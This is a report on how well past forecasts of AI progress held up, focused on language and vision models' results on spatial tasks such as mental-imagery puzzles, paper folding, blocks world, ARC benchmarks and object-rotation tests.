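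The same year, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had also learned only from text, and its larger versions could do short sums. Correct sums don't refute Bender and Koller's main argument, that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. But Bender and Koller were wrong to infer a limit on the model's answers from a theory about its understanding. GPT-3's developers made a similar mistake when they reasoned from its architecture about the Word in Context test.

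In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". The Navier–Stokes announcement came just over a year later. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted the recent progress in mathematics.

A more careful claim of this kind is still open. In November 2026, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted an AI-generated proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that the second half is "pretty far off". He guesses this because the AI could build on a human research programme from the 1980s for the first half, but has nothing similar for the second.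 Witten gave no date, so nobody can score his guess precisely, but an early solution would count against his reasoning.

### Late arrivals: ability, reliability or use

Organising a child's birthday party looks much easier than research mathematics. An agent has to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food and decorations within a budget. Planned Obsolescence judged that models could already do each part, but found no documented case of an agent doing the whole job. It also asked two AI models whether this had ever happened. Anthropic's Fable answered that it probably had, without anyone reporting it, and OpenAI's Sol answered that it probably hadn't.

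Reliability could explain the gap. If planning a party takes 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes all 30 without a mistake only 40% of the time. For a wedding with 200 steps, an agent that gets each one right 99.5% of the time would finish without a mistake about 37% of the time. These step counts are invented, and a good agent would notice and fix some of its mistakes. But it can't discard a wrong order that a caterer has already received, as it could a failed proof.

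The children's party may also be a task that agents could do but haven't been used for. The writer suggests that an agent might manage it if somebody spent more on set-up and computing than the party is worth. She doesn't accept that explanation for the wedding, because a company could make money from an agent that planned weddings. For the wedding, she expects the obstacle to be weak reliability and judgement.

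The missed forecasts for 2025 also mix these causes:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code. This depends on use as well as ability, because programmers may go on writing code that a model could have written.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. Employers have to trust an agent before they give it a job, so reliability matters as much as peak ability.
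- Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human. This concerns ability, but it names no task, and a model that can prove a famous theorem and can't plan a wedding doesn't clearly pass or fail.

AI Forecast Ledger also lists an older miss, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Like Altman's prediction, it was about an occupation. The survey respondents gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks, which may be inconsistent, but these two misses suggest that their caution about occupations was reasonable.

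Forecasts of events that came later than predicted seem to be off by less than the mathematics forecast. Todd estimates that when the leaders of AI companies predicted something within six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. The comparison slightly favours the company leaders, though, because the error in an overdue prediction keeps growing until the event happens.

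### Why the remembered cases mislead

People remember and repeat forecasts that failed strikingly, so a collection of famous misses is a poor guide to how accurate forecasts usually are. AI Forecast Ledger says it records the "loudest" public predictions. Of its 11 forecasts, five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. This 20% hit rate applies only to bold claims that attracted attention.

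Accurate forecasts are often dull. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Even a perfectly calibrated survey would produce striking misses. Models should solve about a quarter of the tasks before the middle half of the forecast range of dates and a quarter after it, which for 39 tasks means about ten early and ten late. Describing only the early ones could wrongly suggest that the researchers underestimate progress, and describing only the late ones could suggest the opposite.

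People also forget what they once thought impossible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who respond to each new achievement by saying that nobody ever denied it was possible, although they had denied it themselves. Their failed forecasts are lost unless somebody wrote them down. Vague forecasts are easier to get right. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would completely transform pure mathematics over the next century, and he seems to have been right.

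The choice of tasks can bias a list before anyone makes a forecast. Planned Obsolescence notes that it chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI systems. A list like this will contain too many tasks that AI solves early compared with ordinary work, where much of the difficulty is finding out what somebody wants.

Scoring every item on a list, including the boring ones, avoids the bias from memory. Planned Obsolescence gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, so about five of the ten should happen by the end of 2026. If they were spread evenly over the year, about three would have happened by mid-August. The Pokémon task and the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad clearly had. A simple computer game had probably become possible too, and the mathematics paper was arguable. The writer felt that the tasks were arriving 30%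 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but a count of two to four is too close to three to confirm that.

Researchers could repeat this count on a larger scale with the AI Impacts surveys, because 32 of the tasks have stayed almost unchanged since 2016. Someone would have to compare what machines can do with the exact wording of each task, and record whether a machine can do it once, can do it reliably, or does it in ordinary use.

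## Spatial tasks described in words

Some forecasts about language models come from theories of the human mind rather than data on models. One theory holds that people solve spatial problems by forming picture-like representations or by drawing on bodily experience of moving around and handling things. If so, a system trained mainly on text should fail at such problems, even when they are stated entirely in words. Researchers have tested language models on several kinds of spatial task, and this prediction held for some but not others.

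### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued along these lines in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that babies learn how the world works mostly by observation, and that the most intelligent AI systems have less common sense than a house cat. He thought prediction was the best available way to train a system, but he wanted machines to learn about the world by predicting video as well as text.

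LeCun's best-known example is an object on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it was.

GPT-4 and later models answer the question correctly. Even if no text states the rule, many sentences imply it, such as one describing a waiter carrying glasses on a tray. One famous question is weak evidence, though, because later models may have seen the answer online.

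LeCun has kept his broader view. In a later interview, quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he says that intelligent behaviour requires understanding the physical world, among other abilities, and argues that models of this type won't lead to superhuman intelligence. That claim is too general to check against a single answer, and a better test needs many previously unpublished items.

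### Building an umbrella from letters

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, ran such a test. They adapted a task that the psychologists Finke, Pinker and Farah published in 1989, in which people imagine letters or shapes, change them step by step, and name the object that results. Psychologists have argued that only someone with a mental picture can do this. One of the original items has three steps:

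1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Rotate it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J to the bottom centre.

The result looks like an umbrella. Most people probably picture it, but words alone can also lead to the answer. A capital D is a straight line on the left with a curve bulging to the right. A quarter turn to the left puts the curve on top and the line at the bottom, making a dome with a flat base. A capital J is an upright stroke with a hook at its lower end, so placing the dome on top of it makes an umbrella. Turning the D the wrong way would make a bowl on a hook instead.

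McCarty and Morales reworded 12 original items for clarity and wrote 48 new ones with two to four steps. In one new item, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third sits on top, and a v hangs below. Ice cream, balloons and a bunch of flowers are all reasonable answers. The models could not have memorized the new items, though they may have seen the old ones.

The researchers also tested 100 people, who each listened to recordings of 15 items and had to answer without drawing. Another 376 people then rated how well each answer described a picture of the intended result, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales rated all the answers too, and the final score is the average of the raters' score and their own.

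| Participant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The top three models clearly beat the human average. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its p-value of 0.0067 was above the 0.0028 significance cutoff they set to account for making 18 comparisons.

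People answered "I don't know" 54 times and the models never did. This difference can't explain the models' lead, because excluding those answers would raise the human average by only about 0.07, even if they had all received the lowest score.

### Longer reasoning and three explanations

GPT-5's score depended heavily on how long it reasoned. Its average rose from 2.04 with the harness's reasoning setting at "minimal" to 2.53 at "low", 2.97 at "medium" and 3.35 at "high". The lowest of these is far below the human average, and the highest is well above it.

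There is a similar gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 2.12, and its reasoning model o3, which scored 3.13. The tested versions date from the same week in April 2025, and McCarty and Morales think the two models may share training data. A forecaster who had seen only GPT-4.1's result could easily have concluded that the theory was correct.

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success:

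- The model reasons with descriptions it learned from text, as in the verbal solution to the umbrella item.
- It reasons with descriptions, but some of its knowledge of how things look comes from images in its training data.
- It forms something like an internal picture.

Researchers found little support for an internal picture. When o3 had to generate an image at each step, its average score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. This doesn't rule out internal pictures, because image generators often make mistakes when combining parts, and those mistakes could have misled the model.

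It is harder to tell whether training on images helped. Qwen 3 VL, a vision-language model, scored 1.99 and its text-only relative Qwen 3 scored 1.58, but the difference could be due to chance. The models that beat people can all take images as input, and none of the text-only models came close. This is consistent with the strict version of the theory, that text alone is not enough, but the text-only models may have done badly because they were weaker in general. The practical forecast, that the language models people use would fail, was wrong.

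The human results also count against the theory. One of the 100 participants reported having no mental imagery and got the fifth-highest score. Overall, participants with more vivid imagery did no better. McCarty and Morales suggest that knowing how objects are arranged may be a separate ability from picturing what they look like. If the task needs only the first ability, a model could plausibly learn it from text.

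### Folding paper in text

The forecast that models would fail was right for another classic test, paper folding, which *MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used. In this test, someone folds a sheet, punches a hole through it, and asks where the holes will be when the sheet is unfolded.

In a simple invented example, someone takes a sheet with four rows and four columns, folds the top half down over the bottom half, folds the left half over the right half, and punches a hole at row 3, column 4. Opening the second fold mirrors the hole into column 1. Opening the first fold mirrors both holes from row 3 into row 2, so the sheet has four holes. Each mirrored row or column number is 5 minus the old one, so a solver can do the whole problem by arithmetic.

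The benchmark's items are harder. Each square consists of two triangles, which gives 32 positions. Some folds are diagonal, so parts of the folded sheet have fewer layers than others. In some items, the folded sheet is turned before the next fold. In the text version, the model receives grids of zeros, ones and letters that show the folded areas and the holes. It must list the position, shape and size of every hole in the unfolded sheet, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

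| Model | Fully correct answers, 315 text items |
|---|---|
| o3 | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.5% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.3% |

On items with at most two steps, o3 got 41% right and people got 75%. The human figure comes from 16 answers, so its standard error is about 11 points, but people probably still did better.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.1 did much worse than the older o3. The harness may be responsible, because users can set how much GPT-5.1 reasons, and GPT-5's results on the imagery task show that such a setting can greatly affect performance. Readers would need to know the setting before treating the 3.2% as evidence about GPT-5.1.

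Yilmaz and colleagues found that almost half of o3's text answers contained too many holes. One cause they identify is that models mirror a hole across a diagonal fold even where the punch went through only one layer of paper. Rotation also led to errors, because it changes the direction in which the sheet opens. If the top half is folded down and the sheet is then turned a quarter to the left, the flap opens from right to left. In a video version of the test, o3 worked out how to open a single horizontal fold 91% of the time, but only 29% of the time when a rotation followed.

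These errors don't show that the models lacked a mental picture. If that were the main problem, giving the model pictures should have helped, but o3 scored 25% with text and 19% with images on the same items, even when Yilmaz and colleagues ignored mistakes about the direction a hole faced, which the text version can't express.

### Turning around in a described room

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. The easiest questions ask for facts about single objects. Harder ones require a change of viewpoint, such as working out that a cup north of someone facing east is on their left.

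All 12 models that could handle the easy questions did much worse when the viewpoint changed. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89% on simple facts to 26% on viewpoint questions. Scores on the rotation questions ranged from 0% to 37% and didn't follow the models' general capability. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, got 37% while GPT-4o got 2%, so a forecast based on a capability index would have ranked them in the wrong order.

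Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43% on viewpoint questions but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. Pan and colleagues did not test models that reason at length by default, leaving them for later work. Their results are poor evidence about such models, given how much reasoning improved GPT-5's imagery score.

Pan and colleagues also gave the test to at least three native speakers of each language, who were not allowed to take notes. They scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from holding a described scene in memory, a problem that people and models share. This counts against the idea that models fail because they have no body, since people with bodies and eyesight did no better.

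However, a human score of exactly zero is suspicious, because people can usually say what will be on their left after they turn around. The test counted skipped questions as wrong and scored answers strictly, so the human result may reflect the test items as much as memory. Until someone explains that result, the models' low scores are also hard to interpret.

Pan and colleagues published numerical forecasts for their planned follow-up tests. They expect viewpoint scores to rise from about 14% to 35–50% if models and people can take notes, and to 40–55% if they see a floor plan. They expect a larger model, with about 70 billion parameters, to score only 15–22%. Unlike LeCun's forecast, these forecasts specify a task, a condition and a range, so the results can clearly prove them wrong.

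### Blocks world and its disguise

Planning researchers have long used a toy problem called blocks world. The solver starts with stacks of blocks and has to reach a target arrangement by moving one block at a time, without moving a block that has another on top of it. The solver doesn't need a picture but has to keep track of where every block is.

Early language models were bad at blocks-world planning problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports poor results for GPT-3 and BLOOM on problems with at most five blocks, most of which could be solved in eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary test, people found the shortest plan 70% of the time. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark built around such problems, reports that GPT-4 also failed most of the benchmark's blocks-world tests, and calls language models "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change.

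The same line of research also used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so that "pick up the block" might become "attack the object". Language models solved at most a few percent of these problems, and none when random strings replaced the words. This suggested that the models had been relying on familiar text about stacking blocks, as one would expect from McCoy and colleagues' work on common and rare tasks.

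A low score on the disguised version could come from the extra burden of ignoring the words' usual meanings and remembering arbitrary rules while planning, rather than from an inability to plan. A planning program would find both versions equally easy, because the rules are identical, but a person would find the disguised one much harder. The plain version may instead overstate a model's planning ability, since the model may get some of its answers from memory.

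The next generation of models made this dispute less important. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Within about a week, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared it with earlier Claude, GPT-4, Llama and Gemini models and classed it as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks when they were written in plain words, 52.8% when they were disguised and 37.3% when they used random strings.

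So o1-preview could often plan without familiar words, which earlier models could not. The disguise still lowered its score from 97.8% to 52.8%. In log-odds, that is a drop of 3.7, about twice the gap that McCoy and colleagues found between GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers with likely answers and on those with unlikely answers. On a set of 110 harder problems, o1-preview's score on the plain version also fell quickly.

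Extrapolating from earlier models' scores on the disguised problems would have given a forecast near zero for o1-preview. Nobody could have predicted the jump from the wording of the problems, because it came from a change in how OpenAI trained the model.

### What separated the solved tasks from the unsolved ones

The theory predicts that models will fail every spatial task, so it can't explain why they did well on some of these tasks and badly on others. The table lists features that explain more of this variation and shows whether a forecaster could have identified each one before any model was tested.

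| Feature | Evidence | Could a forecaster have named it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | more folds and harder block problems lowered scores | yes |
| Amount to keep track of | a few blocks, compared with 32 positions in uneven layers | yes |
| Rotation and symmetry | easy with a single letter, hard when they affect later steps | partly |
| Tolerance for small errors | a rough umbrella earns points, a misplaced hole doesn't | yes |
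| Unfamiliar wording | disguised blocks world | yes |
| Training to reason at length | GPT-4.1 and o3, earlier models and o1-preview | not from the task |

The number of steps matters less than it seems. If the average blocks-world plan had eight steps, o1-preview's 97.8% would mean it got each step right 99.7% of the time. The longest paper-folding items have six folds and rotations, and even if every item were that long, o3's 25% would imply only 79% accuracy per step. The folding steps must be harder, probably because each one can move several holes and change the number of layers.

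Going by the theory, a forecaster would have looked at rotation first, but rotation only partly predicts which tasks a model will solve. In the umbrella item, the model rotates one familiar shape and doesn't need to keep track of the rotation afterward. In paper folding, the rotation changes the meaning of every earlier fold. A forecaster could have noticed this difference by reading the instructions closely, but would have predicted the same result for both tasks by asking only whether they involved rotation.

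The scoring rule may explain the difference between the imagery and paper-folding results as much as any spatial feature does. On the imagery task, a model can be slightly wrong about where the J goes and still recognize an umbrella, and a half-right answer earns partial credit. In paper folding, o3 averaged 47% when given credit for each correct hole, nearly twice its score for fully correct answers. The imagery answers are also common objects, so a model can use general knowledge to choose a likely one, but that knowledge doesn't help it guess the positions of holes.

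Letting models write and run code could change how these tasks rank in difficulty. A short program can fold a grid, turn it and mirror the holes, and a standard search program can solve small blocks-world problems however they are worded. Code would help less with the umbrella item, because its last step is to recognize an object. These studies scored the models' written answers and didn't test models that could run code.

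None of the studies included the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models tested were Gemini 3 Pro for the imagery task, GPT-5.1 for paper folding, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash for the described homes, and o1-preview for blocks world.

On the text version of paper folding, o3 scored 25%. During 2025, the best scores on four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rose by 0.5 to 2.1 in log-odds. If scores on paper folding rose at the same rates, the best model 18 months after o3 would score roughly between 41% and 89%. The lower end may be more realistic, because companies competed on those four benchmarks and have had less reason to train for paper folding.

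## Spatial tasks shown as pictures or grids

On the paper-folding test, o3 did only somewhat better with text than with images, so most of its errors came from reasoning about the folds rather than from reading the picture. On other tasks, a model may reason well about a scene it has misread. Developers fix these two failures in different ways, so a forecaster who can tell them apart can better estimate how long each will last.

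### How a model receives a picture

A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, a network that cuts a picture into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The language part of the model processes these lists together with the word tokens. Suppose the picture is 448 pixels wide and each patch is 14 pixels wide, so 32 patches fit across it. If a puzzle grid with 30 columns fills the picture, each cell is almost 15 pixels wide. The patches don't line up with the cells, so most patches contain parts of at least two cells, and the model has to reconstruct the grid from these parts.

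A forecaster can give the model the same items as text to find out whether its errors come from seeing or reasoning. If the model solves 40% of them as pictures and 85% as text, it can do the reasoning and loses most of its points reading the picture. If it solves 40% as pictures and 42% as text, a better vision encoder wouldn't help much.

Comparing results on the picture and text versions of a task is useful only if the text version is a good one. A grid written out row by row keeps horizontal neighbours together but separates vertical neighbours by a whole row, which can create new difficulties. A written description can also make an item too easy, because the person who wrote it has already identified what the model would have to find in the picture.

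Two further checks don't require access to the model's internals. The forecaster can ask the model to copy the picture into text, then check the copy for errors. She can also ask the question without the picture. If the score hardly changes, the model was answering from the wording of the question.

### One ARC puzzle

Among spatial puzzles, ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) has the best-documented series of forecasts and results. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The files store each colour as a digit, and language models usually receive these digits instead of the coloured squares that people see.

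In this invented example, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1         Example 2         Test
in      out       in      out       in      out
11000   22000     10000   10000     01000   ?
10010   20010     00110   00220     01011
00000   00000     00110   00220     00001
01100   01100     00000   00000     10001
00000   00000     11000   11000     10001
```

In both examples, one group of touching blue cells turns red. From Example 1 alone, the rule could be to recolor the group in the top left corner or the largest one. Example 2 rules out the corner, because the single cell there stays blue. In the test, the largest group is the five-cell hook on the right, so the answer is 01000, 01022, 00002, 10002, 10002.

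Most people would see the hook at once in a picture. In the text, neighboring cells of its long stroke are five digits apart. The 1 that starts the fourth row comes directly after the 1 that ends the third, although they are on opposite sides of the grid.

An answer counts only if every cell is right, so large grids should be harder even when the rule is simple. At 99.9% accuracy per cell, a model would get 98% of 5-by-5 grids right but only 41% of 30-by-30 grids, the largest allowed.

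### o3 and the forecast for ARC-AGI-2

Language models scored poorly for years on the first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that aren't public, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing. At the earlier pace of just over one point a year, reaching 75.7% would have taken more than 50 years.

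The preview model had some advantages. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and it made six attempts at each test puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. ARC Prize later estimated that the cheaper run cost $26 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

ARC Prize still saw a real change in ability, and argued that more computing power would not have brought GPT-4 to this level. If so, no one could have predicted the jump from the trend in earlier scores, just as no one could have predicted o1-preview's jump in blocks-world from earlier scores there.

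The next version, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format but harder puzzles. The report predicted that it would challenge o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute", while a smart person would score over 95%. In April 2025, the o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored 3.0% on it at the medium reasoning setting.

The forecast was right but imprecise, since someone who expected 3% and someone who expected 28% could both have made it. It was also about the o3 preview, while the result came from the released o3, which scored only 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at the medium setting. If the preview's lead in log-odds had carried over to ARC-AGI-2, the preview would have scored about 8% in its cheaper run and 16% in the expensive one. This assumes that the two benchmarks have the same slope, but it suggests that the forecast would have held for the preview too. ARC Prize also had early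 test results, so it wasn't predicting from the description of the puzzles alone.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose much faster than the early results suggested. xAI's Grok 4 led with 16% later in 2025, and by February 2026 the best score was 84.6%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its own GPT-6 Astra. People average about 60%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 84.6% within ten months, a gain of 5.2 in log-odds. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld, which rose fastest in the AI Digest survey, gained 2.1 in a year. A forecaster who assumed that pace for ARC-AGI-2 would have expected about 15% in February 2026.

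### Five probabilities from June 2024

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay published six months before the o3 result, cites language models' poor results on blocks world, scheduling problems and ARC as reasons to doubt that they can reason in unfamiliar situations. Its author assigned probabilities to five outcomes, then revised them about four months later in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), after o1-preview did well on disguised blocks-world problems.

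Three of the outcomes refer to the "grand prize mark", which meant solving 85% of the ARC puzzles. Hybrid systems combine a language model with other software. The essay's example is Ryan Greenblatt's system, which paired GPT-4o with a Python interpreter.

| Outcome | June 2024 | Revised | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at blocks world and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | yes |
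| Models on their own reach the mark before hybrid systems | 10% | 20% | arguably, in December 2024 |
| GPT-5 or Claude 4 can reach it with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% | probably |
| GPT-6 or Claude 5 can do so | 75% | 90% | yes |
| The current architecture, with tools, does original AI research | 65% | 80% | no agreed test |

The outcome the author thought least likely is the hardest to judge. o3 scored 87.5% about six weeks after the revision. At that time, the best combination of competition entries had scored 81% on a separate private set. But the o3 run cost far more than the $10,000 the public leaderboard allowed, and the o3 run within that limit scored 75.7%. It's also debatable whether a model that makes 1,024 attempts at each puzzle is working "entirely on its own".

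The essay limited GPT-5 and Claude 4 to 10,000 model calls per puzzle. Before either model came out, o3 had passed the threshold with about a tenth as many calls, so this forecast probably shouldn't count as a miss. But the essay also defined a new generation by an increase in compute like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and outsiders can't check whether a model meets that definition. The outcome for GPT-6 is clearer, since OpenAI lists a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-6 Astra.

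The accuracy of the author's forecasts depends almost entirely on whether a judge counts o3 as a model on its own. If all three outcomes about the mark count as having happened, the June probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and the revised probabilities score 0.24. If o3 doesn't count as a model on its own and a hybrid reached the mark first, the scores improve to 0.08 and 0.04.

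A reader who checked the scheduling benchmark found many errors, which also weakens one of the three reasons for doubt. One problem asked for a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16 days unless a travel day counts for both cities. A forecaster should try to solve a few items herself before treating a low score as a limit of the models.

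### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaced single puzzles with small games. As Buntz explains, an agent gets no instructions and has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can still use it. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, and the other cost about $26,000.

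OpenAI had pressed for such settings about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on these games. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction.

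Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a large improvement. If OpenAI's tripling applies to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% with the two extra settings.

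Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off, according to TNW. That is 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. Most of its failures on the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of its earlier work rather than from misreading the screen or reasoning badly. A forecaster who took the low scores as a sign of weak spatial ability would have underestimated how easily they could rise.

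ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked what was happening in its own shorthand. This approach works when a scene consists of a few distinct parts that a model can write down exactly, as scenes in all three ARC benchmarks do.

### Rotated objects and rearranged rooms

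Photographs and drawings of solid objects are harder to turn into symbols, and people did much better than models on them in several 2026 tests. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

| Test | Best model | Model's score | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which stack of cubes is not a rotation of the original? | GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 79% | 33% |
| Was the rotation small, medium or large? | GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33% |
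| Where are things, before or after a change to the room? | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 87.2% | 26% |

The cube test comes from *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026), which used 40 problems from the SpatialViz benchmark. With so few problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 points, but the gap between models and people is more than three times that error.

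GPT-5.2 then received a program that could rotate the stacks. The model sent commands such as "left 30 degrees" and got back pictures of the result. Its score rose to no more than 62.5% over ten runs, which suggests that picturing rotations wasn't its only problem. When one command brought every stack to the same standard position, the score reached 97.5%. The model could therefore compare two stacks seen from the same side, but it couldn't use the rotation commands to turn one stack to match another.

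A smaller experiment suggests that models have trouble choosing the next command because they can't tell which way an object has just turned. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 an object before and after a 15-degree turn in each of six directions, and it named the direction correctly only once. When the object turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible.

The cause seems to be training rather than the basic design of the network. VGGT, a vision model of the same general type trained to work out camera positions, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of pictures, while the language model with the rotation program found it for 14.

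*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on rotation with eight kinds of question, using 73 products photographed every 5 degrees on a turntable. The models averaged 87.8% when asked whether an object had turned, but only 40.5%, not far above guessing, when asked whether the turn was small, medium or large.

When three of the open models chose an exact angle from nine options, between 92% and almost 100% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. They kept giving these answers after the researchers removed the pictures, so the bias comes largely from text. People chose the exact angle 56.5% of the time, but their wrong answers were mostly close to the right angle, such as 45 degrees instead of 30.

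The models' activations did contain some of this information. Wang and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations, and the probes predicted the approximate size of a turn much more accurately than the models did. Decoding this information and giving it back to three models as text raised their average scores by 8 to 13 points. For exact angles, the probes did little better than the models, so the activations probably held only weak information about them. An outside forecaster can't run a probe but can still use the general finding that a wrong answer about a picture doesn't prove the vision encoder missed the relevant detail.

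*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,862 questions about 182 real scenes. Some questions are about the scene as photographed. Others describe a change the model never sees, such as moving or removing an object, and ask how things would then be arranged. For example, if a cup stands on a book and someone slides the book away, the cup goes with it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 67% on unchanged scenes, 69% after a rotation of the whole layout and 45% after a change to one object. Rotating the whole layout preserves the objects' positions relative to each other, but moving one object changes only some of these relations, and the model has to keep track of which.

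### Which gaps last

ARC's designers looked for puzzles that have unfamiliar rules but are easy for people. This choice reliably produced low model scores at launch, but it didn't predict a lasting gap between models and people. Models overtook the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year of its release, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose above 60% within six months.

Difficulty with fine perception is a more likely explanation. ARC gives models exact digits, while the rotation tests, where they did worst, require them to judge depth and angle from pixels. But perception can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail at spatial problems without pictures. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tested three models on 285 problems given as written specifications, such as joining a list of points into a correct set of triangles. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied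 for the best score, 57.6%.

Many of the wrong answers looked plausible piece by piece but broke a condition on the whole. Another language model made this diagnosis and may have misjudged some cases. More reasoning helped only up to a point. On the group of problems with the most compact answers, GPT-5.2's score rose from 4% to 76% as its output limit grew from about 1,000 to 33,000 tokens, then fell to 73% when the limit doubled. Access to a Python interpreter raised its score on the triangle problems from 16% to 64%. Vira and Harris didn't test people, so these results show that the problems are hard for models but not that people do better.

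A change of viewpoint does not always make a task hard for models. They did badly when they had to say how a turned object would look, and when Pan and colleagues asked about viewpoints in described homes. But Gemini 3.5 Flash handled a rotated room as well as an unchanged one. Forecasters should ask whether the change affects everything alike or alters only some relations.

The clearest evidence concerns training data. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on questions generated in the same way as their benchmark, and its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every other model they tested. Its average score on six other spatial benchmarks also rose. Six models that developers had already trained for spatial tasks scored between 26% and 29%, about the same as guessing, so the gain came from training on closely related questions rather than on spatial questions in general.

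Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer trained on, but they can check whether a benchmark has a public training set, a prize and a leaderboard that companies want to lead, as ARC did. Without these, general progress has improved performance on rotation tasks surprisingly little. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o, a model about two years older, by 11 points at judging whether a rotation was small, medium or large, but by only 1 point at choosing the picture that shows an object after it has been rotated.

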